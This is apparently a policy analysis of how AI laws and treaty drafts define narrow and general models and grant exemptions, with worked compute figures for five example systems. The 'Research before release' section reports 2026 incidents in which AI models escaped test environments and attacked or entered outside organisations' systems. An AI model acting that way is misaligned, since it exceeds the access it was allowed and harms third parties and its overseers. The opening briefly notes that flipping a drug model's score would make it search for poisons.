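where E is the predicted effect on a disease and T is the predicted toxicity, and keeps the molecules with the highest scores. Anyone who can edit the program could change the score to S = T, and the model would then search for poisons. The medical model has a narrow use but general abilities, while the drug model is narrow in both respects and could still help to kill people.

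### Permission from the treaty's officials

MIRI's draft treaty has two main versions, one on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and one in the November 2025 paper. Both allow exceptions to the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. Article IV of the website version lets the treaty's agency authorise "specific carveouts" if two-thirds of its Executive Council agree. It gives safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples, and allows carveouts for other activities.

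A carve-out can let developers exceed 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight. It can also make approval the default for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which otherwise need a review. For such a review, the developer's government reports the run before it starts, hands over all the training code with an estimate of the compute, and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead. But the agency can extend the period any number of times by giving notice, and the government can only appeal against excessive delay. During training, the agency can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities.

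The medical model would probably need none of this. If its developer used about as much compute as the maker of the letter-writing app, 3 × 10^19 FLOP, the run would fall far below the monitoring threshold. The developer could then adapt a general model without needing an exemption for medicine. MIRI accepts this because the agreement aims to stop new advances while letting people keep using existing AI. A much heavier adaptation would need permission, since the treaty separately limits further training of finished models to 10^23 FLOP.

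If the drug company needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have to ask for a carve-out, presumably as medical technology. The outcome could depend on whether the phrase "deemed safe by the Director-General" is read as covering every carve-out or only the unnamed "other activities". On the second reading, the council could exempt a drug model that the Director-General considered dangerous.

Article IV also has no test for safety, and it is unclear which dangers count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists new biological weapons among the risks of advanced AI, but MIRI thinks humanity could probably survive them and directs the agreement at superintelligence. On this reasoning, a Director-General could approve the drug model, because a program that only designs molecules is hardly a step towards superintelligence. The text would also allow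 another Director-General to refuse it because of the poisons.

The two versions also differ on who decides:

| | Website version | Paper, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants a carve-out | The agency, after a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes it |
| Members needed to block one on a council of two | One | One |
| Members needed to block one on a council of nine | Four | One |
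| Research on specific applications | No express exemption | "Permitted and encouraged" |

In the paper, the council starts with only the United States and China, so either could block an exemption under both procedures. The difference between the procedures would matter if the council grew, because the paper gives every new member a veto.

### Research on narrow applications

A developer with permission to train a narrow model may still need permission to improve the methods used to build it. *Article VIII* of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website restricts improvements to the methods behind frontier models when those improvements would make AI more capable, or more efficient to develop or use. MIRI's paper defines these methods broadly, to include model designs, training algorithms and ways of selecting data. Drug researchers use many of the same methods, so the website's wording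 could restrict a better algorithm for training models on molecules, even if its inventors never tried it on language.

The paper's version is more lenient. It restricts only research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It permits work on specific applications, including drug discovery, provided that the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

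In the paper's overview, MIRI promises to allow "narrow AI models", but its treaty article permits "application-specific" research. "Narrow" describes what a model can do, while "application-specific" describes what people intend to do with it. The medical model is application-specific without being narrow. The condition about general capabilities partly makes up for this difference, because a project that improved the medical model's reasoning on every subject would lose the exemption.

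Researchers can't always tell in advance whether a project will meet that condition. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, so a reviewer could reasonably have called the project application-specific. MIRI's paper cites an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An exemption for applied research would probably have allowed one of the discoveries that MIRI most wants to prevent.

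The paper partly addresses this with a list of approved techniques. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only techniques on the list, so the drug company would need approval for a new method as well as for a large training run. A research division would decide whether to ban restricted work or allow it under monitoring, and would answer researchers' questions about which work is restricted. It could also place American and Chinese auditors in projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. The drug company might then have to show unpublished work to auditors from a rival country.

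Even the paper's version leaves some narrow work in doubt. For example, a company might design a more efficient AI chip for hearing aids. The chip has a specific application and will never be used to train a superintelligence, but both versions list the design of more efficient AI chips as restricted research. The company could cite the paper's statement that it restricts only research relevant to superintelligence or verification. Under the website's wording, the company could only hope for a favorable classification.

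### A list of favoured tools

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have named specialised tools in the law itself. The bill never became law. It would have created a federal agency and sorted AI systems into four levels of concern, with an initial boundary of 10^24 FLOP between low and medium concern. Developers of high-concern systems would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment.

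The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through the bill section by section. It offered a fast-track form of less than two pages for tools such as:

- self-driving cars and navigation systems
- recommendation engines and search engines
- fraud detection
- weather and economic forecasting
- tools for locating mineral deposits
- image generators

These tools would still have needed a permit, but their developers could have applied with a short form. That would have been a considerable benefit to a company that otherwise had to defend its plans for security, insurance, testing and emergency shutdown.

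A list gives developers more certainty than a phrase such as "deemed safe", because the maker of a weather model can check it and know which form to fill in. But the same name can cover very different systems over time. Many search engines used to return only links and now also write answers with a general language model. A company could train a new general model for its search engine, so the name alone does not show that a model is narrow. Image generation is also a doubtful entry, since Google's video generator Veo 3 could solve mazes it had not been trained to solve.

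Thezvi similarly objects that access to the fast track should depend mostly on what a system can do. The blogger also sees a reasonable case for the list, since a full review would waste everyone's time if a company only fine-tunes an existing model to recommend films. That defence works for small changes to an already assessed model, but less well when a company trains a large new model and labels it as a listed use.

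The examples include neither the medical model nor the drug model. The drug company could correctly argue that its model is as specialised in breadth as a weather model. But if the name were enough to qualify, adding "drug design" to the list would be a mistake, because a model that can find nerve agents would get the same short form as one that cannot. "Medical assistant" also sounds specialised, but the model behind it could be one of the most general in the world.

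Listed tools need a test that can move them off the fast track if they turn out to be general or dangerous. The bill's test for medium-concern systems is a suitable starting point. Developers would have tested these systems every month, and if a system scored 80% on any of several benchmarks, its developer would have had to stop training it and report it as high-concern. The same test for listed tools would catch the search company's general model if the benchmarks measured general ability. The benchmarks would also have to measure how well a system designs poisons to catch the drug model.

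### Software that keeps to its subject

A law can also describe the limits of exempt software and let developers judge whether their software stays within them. Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, takes this approach to chatbots. Developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and the Federal Trade Commission would set minimum safeguards.

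The draft defines a chatbot as a service or application that accepts open-ended input and produces new responses that its developer has not fully determined in advance. It excludes software only if its responses are "limited to contextualized replies" and it cannot respond on a range of topics outside "a narrow specified purpose". This exclusion seems to describe products such as an airline's assistant that can only discuss bookings.

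Whether the medical model qualifies for the exclusion depends largely on how a court reads the word "unable". Its developer can instruct it to refuse questions about law or programming, but the model would still be able to answer them. A strict court would ask whether any prompt could get the product to answer questions on other topics, while a lenient one would ask what it does in normal use. The strict reading would deny the exclusion to the airline's assistant and nearly every other product that runs on a general language model.

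The draft does not define "contextualized replies" either. Almost everything a chatbot writes responds to the context of a conversation, so on a broad reading the condition adds nothing. If the phrase means short replies tied to a particular transaction, such as the status of an order, the medical model would fail the condition and its developer would owe users a duty of care. The narrower reading is better because a chatbot that stays on its subject can still kill a patient with bad advice about a dose, so a limit on topic alone is a poor reason to excuse its developer from that duty.

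The drug model probably isn't a chatbot, because it takes molecular data and doesn't hold open-ended conversations with its users. Adding a text box might bring it within the definition, but its developer could then argue that it discusses only chemistry, a topic that includes designing toxins. The duty of care would help little anyway, since it protects the chatbot's users and a toxin's likely victims are other people. The draft's separate testing programme for advanced AI, which has its own definitions, would be a more natural place to deal with weapons.

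The EU AI Act has a similar-sounding exception, but it concerns whether a system is high-risk. Systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and the triage of emergency patients, are normally high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a listed system can avoid that classification if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only "a narrow procedural task". The recitals' examples of such tasks include sorting incoming documents and detecting duplicate applications. The exception never covers a listed system that profiles people, and a provider who relies on it must document the reasons.

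In Article 6(3), "narrow" describes the task, however general the model that performs it. An ambulance service could use a general language model to copy details from emergency calls into a standard form, which is probably a narrow procedural task. If it used the same model to rank callers by urgency, the model would influence who gets help first, and the exception would not apply. The model is still general-purpose in both cases, and the one-third rule normally determines whether a company that adapts it takes on a provider's duties.

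The medical model might not be able to use the exception. If it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification, it is high-risk under another part of Article 6, to which the exception does not apply. The developer of a drug-design model doesn't need the exception, because drug design is not on the Annex III list. The Act's high-risk rules would therefore place more requirements on a program that ranks ambulance calls than on one that can design poisons. That makes sense for rules about how companies and public bodies treat people, but it shows why Article 6(3) cannot serve as a general test of which AI is safe.

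### Research before release

The AI Act's exclusion for research does not depend on how narrow a model is, so it can cover a chatbot model trained with 10^26 FLOP as well as a speech transcriber. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) goes further and excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before their release.

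The exclusion became controversial in 2026, when several companies' models got out of their test environments. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during testing, and Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the EU should update the Act to cover models still in testing.

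The Commission has not been entirely consistent about whether its rules cover testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes its view that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. The Commission had also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing code. This suggests that at least some duties cover testing. But an October report by the Italian news site Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, quotes an official as saying the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market.

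Under the October position, a developer's duties begin when the model escapes, which is too late to require a secure test environment. If the duties begin with pre-training, the Commission can ask whether the developer assessed the risk of an escape in advance. That seems to be the reasoning behind its planned investigations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that by December the Commission was planning formal proceedings. It cited people familiar with the matter, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment despite the research exemptions. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information.

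The companies have a serious counterargument. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around ideas such as placing a product on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. Releasing a model would end the exclusion, but a company may never release it. Article 2(8) does not exclude testing "in real world conditions", but the Act's definition of such testing describes a deliberate trial to gather data, which fits an accidental escape badly.

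Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposes a different boundary. It argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, even if no customer ever uses it. The Act might also apply to a foreign developer whose staff in the EU use the output of an internal system deployed abroad. Apollo treats running a model in a test as research and giving it to employees for their daily work as deployment. This distinction is attractive because an internal model that writes a company's software can do as much damage as one on sale. It is harder to apply in an AI laboratory, where employees' daily work is often research on the next model.

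For the medical model, the exclusion would cover tests on old patient records. A trial with hospital patients would probably fall outside it, because that is testing in real-world conditions. The general language model on which the medical model is built is already on the market, so its developer's duties continue throughout.

The drug company may never release its model, because it can sell the medicines without doing so. Article 2(8) covers research on AI models, which does not obviously include using a finished model to research something else. But Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The company could argue that finding new molecules fits that description, and the Commission could answer that a commercial drug programme has other purposes too. Neither exclusion depends on whether the model can design toxins, so other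 laws, such as those on chemical weapons, would have to control that danger.

### Correcting mistakes case by case

Official permission works better for the two test models than a list or a limit on topic, at least in principle, because officials can examine each model. They could approve the drug model on condition that only vetted chemists use it and that nobody can change its toxicity score. They could test the medical model on subjects outside medicine before deciding whether its name is accurate. If they were too strict with one developer, they could be more lenient with the next without waiting for legislators to amend a definition.

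Thezvi adds that rules without any discretion have to be stricter for everyone. If a regulator must approve every applicant who meets the formal conditions, those conditions have to be safe even when a developer tries to get around them. A regulator that may consider an applicant's good faith can ask less of a careful developer. But Thezvi was uneasy about how much discretion the 2024 bill would have given officials, who could have considered an applicant's reputation and resources. That could help established companies and keep out newcomers, or anyone the government of the day disliked.

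Under MIRI's treaty, lobbying would also be international. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could hold up exemptions for the other's carmakers or drug companies for commercial reasons. They might also trade approvals, each accepting a doubtful model from the other. Because Article IV has no test for safety, outsiders would struggle to show that either had happened.

Delay could be just as harmful. If the agency can review 400 training runs a year and receives 500 applications, its backlog grows by 100 a year. After four years, a new applicant would wait a year for the agency to begin. Unlimited extensions would let the agency fall this far behind without breaking any rule. A large company can keep staff and chips idle while it waits, but a university hospital may give up on the project.

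Case-by-case correction also works better for some mistakes than for others. Officials who wrongly refuse a driving model can approve it a year later, although accidents it would have prevented will have happened in the meantime. If they wrongly approve a drug model, they cannot recall it once its developer has published the weights. Discretion is therefore most valuable before training and before release, which is also when delays hurt developers most.

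Article IV's presumption of approval could combine a list with discretion. The agency could name driving models as a class and let their developers start quickly, but still have the power to stop any training run that produced unexpected abilities. A time limit on reviews and published reasons for each decision would make delay and favouritism less likely. MIRI would also have to define "safe" and decide whether it covers a model that could never become superintelligent but could design a nerve agent.

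## Five AI systems tested against the complete definitions

An exemption adds a condition to a definition, because the law then covers only systems that meet the other conditions and are not exempt. The effect of each condition depends on whether the drafters join it to the others with "and" or "or".

### How conditions combine

Logicians write ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". Let X, Y and Z stand for three conditions, such as broad training data, a wide range of tasks and a large amount of compute. If a law requires all three, it covers a system when

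X ∧ Y ∧ Z,

and the system escapes when

¬X ∨ ¬Y ∨ ¬Z.

If a law covers only systems that meet all three conditions, a developer can avoid it by failing whichever condition is easiest to fail. If meeting any one condition is enough, the developer has to fail all three, but the law also covers narrow systems that meet a single condition by accident.

The difference is large even when each condition is fairly accurate. Suppose each of the three wrongly fits 10% of narrow systems, and the errors are independent. Of 1,000 narrow systems, a definition with "and" catches

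1,000 × 0.1^3 = 1,

while one with "or" catches

1,000 × (1 − 0.9^3) = 271.

Joining the conditions with "and" misses more general systems than joining them with "or". If each of three conditions independently misses 10% of these systems, "and" misses 271 in 1,000 and "or" misses one. The actual gap is probably smaller, because companies tend to train their largest models on their broadest data, so a system that meets one condition is more likely to meet the others.

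California's legislators joined their criteria with "and". They wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53. Sanders and Casar were more worried about missing a dangerous system, so they used "or" between the two halves of their definition of superintelligence. They also used it between the ban on superintelligence, the restriction on precursor traits and the pause.

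Let F be a model's total training compute in FLOP, and P the part used after pretraining. The texts then reduce to these formulas:

| Text | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | G ∧ R ∧ I | Significant generality, competence in a wide range of distinct tasks, and suitability for many downstream systems |
| Commission's guidelines | (F > 10^23) ∧ M, as a presumption | Enough compute, and output in the form of language, images or video |
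| California SB 53 | B ∧ D ∧ A ∧ (F > 10^26) | Broad data, design for generality, adaptability to many tasks, and enough compute |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | F > 10^26 | Enough compute |
| Sanders-Casar pause | F ≥ 10^25 | Enough compute |
| MIRI agreement | ((F > 10^24) ∨ (P > 10^23)) ∧ ¬E | Too much training in total or too much after pretraining, without an exemption |

In the EU, the guidelines' formula determines who has to produce evidence, and the Act's formula determines whether a model is general-purpose. The summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu adds breadth as a requirement, so a model would have to exceed 10^23 FLOP of training compute, produce a listed output and perform a wide range of tasks. Taken literally, that version would exclude every model without a listed output, however many tasks it could do.

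### The five systems and the results

One of the five systems is real and four are hypothetical:

- The driving model (hypothetical) took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It takes in video and puts out steering commands.
- The genome model is Evo 2, with its compute rounded to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. It reads and writes DNA.
- The small chatbot (hypothetical) has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.
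- The coding model (hypothetical) took 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its developer used 4 × 10^25 for pretraining on code and software manuals, and 1.6 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning on programming exercises. It returns only code.
- The general frontier model (hypothetical) took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It writes, programs, translates and analyses data about as well as any model on sale.

The table shows how the texts would apply if all of them were in force before training began, the developers released their models in both the EU and the United States, and nobody had granted an exemption. For the Sanders-Casar bill, the table covers only the pause. For the MIRI agreement, "caught" means prohibited.

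| System | EU AI Act and guidelines | SB 53 | S. 2938 | Sanders-Casar pause | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Caught | Caught |
| Genome model | Unclear | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |
| Small chatbot | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught, but monitored |
| Coding model | Unclear | Unclear | Caught | Caught | Caught |
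| General frontier model | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | Caught | Caught |

Errors in measuring compute are unlikely to change these answers. The European Commission accepts errors of up to 30%. With an error that large, the small chatbot could have used up to 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP, still below MIRI's limit, and the coding model as little as 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, still above the two American thresholds. The other three systems also stay on the same side of every threshold. All three unclear answers come from wording about breadth, data or output. The three tests based on compute alone give a definite, though often odd, answer for every system.

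### The driving model and the general frontier model

Only the EU's test separates the driving model from the general frontier model, which could do much of an office's work. The other four tests classify the two models the same way.

The driving model used 200 times the compute threshold in the Commission's guidelines, but it doesn't generate language, images or video, so its provider can presume that the rules on general-purpose models do not apply. The Commission could still try to show that the model is general, perhaps by counting parking and motorway driving as distinct tasks, but even a complete list of driving tasks would hardly be a wide range. The model also exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but that threshold applies only to general-purpose models.

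The Sanders-Casar pause has no such first step, and the driving model used twice its compute threshold. A carmaker using 20,000 chips that together perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations after about 35 hours of training, pass the pause's threshold after about two weeks, and finish the model in 29 days. The training could become illegal at either point without any change in the model's abilities.

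The two bans would then treat the carmaker differently. Under the treaty version in If Anyone Builds It, a government that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the agency's approval. The carmaker would have a fair chance of approval, because the treaty names self-driving vehicles as a possible exemption. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the carmaker would have to wait for the pause to end and then obtain a federal charter, even though its product can only drive. Chartered companies would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

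The general frontier model is a foundation model in California but not a frontier model, even though hardly any model on sale is better. It meets three of the four conditions for a frontier model because it learned from broad data, its developer designed it for general use, and people can adapt it to almost any office task. But a model must meet all four conditions, and this one used only half the required compute.

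This result is hard to reconcile with the statute's stated purpose, which in AGORA's copy is to alert the public to risks from "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems".

For the same reason, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not cover the general frontier model, provided a court does not count the compute used to run the model. Training the model on the carmaker's chips would take about 72 days. Slightly more than 72 further days of training would bring it under both the bill and SB 53.

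In the EU, the general frontier model meets both the guidelines' presumption and the Act's definition. Its training compute is five times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so it would normally have the heavier duties as well. Only the European test covers this model but not the driving model, because it combines compute with other conditions.

### The genome model

How EU law classifies the genome model depends first on whether DNA letters count as "language". To decide this, a regulator would need to know whether people can use the model's output to communicate about anything other than DNA. The training records would show whether the developer included ordinary writing. If so, evaluators could give the model the start of an English sentence and see whether it continues sensibly.

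If DNA is not language, the provider can presume that the rules do not apply, and the Commission would have to show that the model is general-purpose. It is unclear whether predicting the effect of a mutation, finding the genes in a stretch of DNA and writing a new genome are three "distinct" tasks or one. Copies of the model saved at different stages of training would be useful evidence. If some copies find genes well but write useless genomes, the skills are separable and the Commission has a case for counting them as distinct tasks. If all the skills improve together, the provider can more easily argue that the model does one thing.

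Even if the genome model performs three or four tasks, they all belong to biology, so it is probably not general-purpose. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's literal version of the test, the provider would not need this argument if it showed that DNA is not language.

MIRI's limit catches the genome model because of its size. A smaller version with 16 billion parameters, trained on the same 9.3 trillion DNA letters, would take

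6 × (16 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 8.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

The developer could train this version under monitoring, although it might be nearly as helpful to someone who wanted to design a virus.

The Sanders-Casar pause doesn't apply to the genome model, which used a fifth of the required compute. However, the bill's ban on precursor traits has no minimum size, and because "or" separates the bill's prohibitions, that ban could apply to the model even though it falls below the compute threshold.

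### The small chatbot

Of the laws compared here, only the EU's covers the small chatbot. The model generates text and used about seven times the compute threshold in the guidelines, so the Commission will presume that it is general-purpose. Its provider could argue that the model does most tasks too badly to count as competent, but unlike the genome model's provider, it would have to supply the evidence itself. The argument would also be awkward for a company that sells the chatbot to answer everyday questions. If the argument failed, the provider would have the lighter set of duties, because the model is far below the systemic-risk threshold.

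The American texts do not restrict the chatbot. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said of the bill, according to Scripps News. His statement is correct for a model this small, which used about a fourteenth of the compute at which the pause begins, but it is less reassuring about future versions of ChatGPT. Tom's Guide expects the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot but could slow the release of more powerful ones.

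Under the MIRI agreement, the developer could train the chatbot after reporting the run. It would also have to report small changes to the training procedure to the agency, which would approve them from a list drawn up beforehand. The *If Anyone Builds It* text allows the agency to refuse the run if its staff do not get enough access to the data.

MIRI's second limit could still stop the developer later. Because the treaty joins the two limits with "or", a model can be small enough in total and still break the limit of 10^23 FLOP on training after the first stage. For this chatbot, that is about

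10^23 ÷ (6 × 8 × 10^9) ≈ 2.1 × 10^12 tokens.

Few developers would fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens. A developer that relied heavily on reinforcement learning could reach the same amount of computation more easily, because the model would have to generate many attempts at each problem. A careful inspector would want to count the computation for those attempts too.

### The coding model

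All three compute-based tests cover the coding model. Its 2 × 10^26 FLOP is twice the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold, 20 times the threshold for the pause and 200 times MIRI's limit. The compute used for its reinforcement learning alone would exceed all three.

The developer's best remaining argument under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is that its model doesn't meet the bill's definition of artificial intelligence. In AGORA's copy, the definition requires, among other things, that the technology use its inputs "to perceive real and virtual environments". A coding model that reads a company's files and checks whether its programs run probably meets this condition. The developer of a genome model of the same size could argue more plausibly that its model perceives no environment, so the bill's definition may be slightly narrower than the compute threshold suggests.

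In the EU, the coding model is presumably general-purpose, because code counts as text. The provider can rebut this by showing that the model does not competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, though it is again unclear what counts as "distinct". Tests on programming alone cannot settle the question. A regulator could instead ask the model for programs that only print an answer, such as a tenancy agreement, a treatment plan for asthma or a short history of Peru. To write such a program well, the model has to compose the text inside it. If the answers are good, the model can handle tasks in law, medicine and history, and the restriction to code only hides this. If the programs run but print nonsense, the provider has strong evidence that its model is narrow.

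A narrow coding model would have no duties under the Act's rules on general-purpose models, but a general one would be far above the threshold for systemic risk and would normally have the heaviest duties under those rules. The provider would therefore have good reason to run these tests before the large training run is finished, while it can still change the data.

Whether the system meets California's definition is uncertain for several reasons, starting with the word "broad". The pretraining data consists of only two kinds of text, code and manuals, but manuals for banking, hospital and shipping software contain a good deal about banks, hospitals and ships. To decide, the state would need an inventory of the data by subject and a sample of the reinforcement learning exercises.

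Whether the model meets the word "designed" is a separate question, which the state could settle with the developer's internal plans and records of the abilities it tested during training. For "adaptable", the state could fine-tune a copy of the model on a few thousand contracts and medical notes and see how quickly it learned each kind of work. The developer needs to win on only one of the three points. If the state had an independent 80% chance of proving each, its chance of proving all three would be 0.8^3, or about 51%.

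The developer could dispute even the compute condition. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the total includes reinforcement learning that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". If the pretrained model handled only code and was not a foundation model, the developer could argue that the reinforcement learning, which made up four-fifths of this model's compute, doesn't count. If a court agreed, the total would fall to 4 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. The argument is weak, because the statute says what the total "shall include" without saying that it includes nothing else, and reinforcement learning is training in any ordinary sense.

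Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the coding model would need federal testing, but the more general frontier model would not. SB 53 could produce the same odd result if the state could prove that the coding model is a foundation model. A drafter could justify this if a very capable coding model were more dangerous than a versatile office assistant, which is possible because it might harm other people's computers. But neither text makes coverage depend on an assessment of that danger.

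### Adding a text output to the driving model

Suppose a new version of the carmaker's driving model generates its own one-sentence explanation for passengers after each manoeuvre, such as "I slowed down because a cyclist was close to the kerb." Everything else stays the same.

In the EU, this feature changes M from false to true. The model already had enough compute, so it now meets the guidelines' presumption, and the result changes from "not caught" to "unclear" until the carmaker shows that the model is still narrow. The doubt is about whether the model can perform a "wide range" of tasks. A regulator could test this by holding a written question, such as "What is the capital of Peru?", up to the car's camera. If the model only reports that a pedestrian is holding a sign, the carmaker's case looks good. If it answers that question and others about law and chemistry, it probably contains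 much of the same information as a general language model, and the result becomes "caught".

Because the model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the EU would also presume that it poses systemic risk. Adding a passenger display could therefore take the carmaker from no duties under these rules to the heaviest ones. The carmaker could avoid this by having ordinary software choose from a few dozen fixed sentences, so that the model itself generated no language.

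The other four answers would not change. The model would still have too little compute to be covered by SB 53 or the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and too much to be exempt from the pause or the MIRI agreement. The pause would also prohibit adding the feature, because it covers modifications to existing systems as well as new training.
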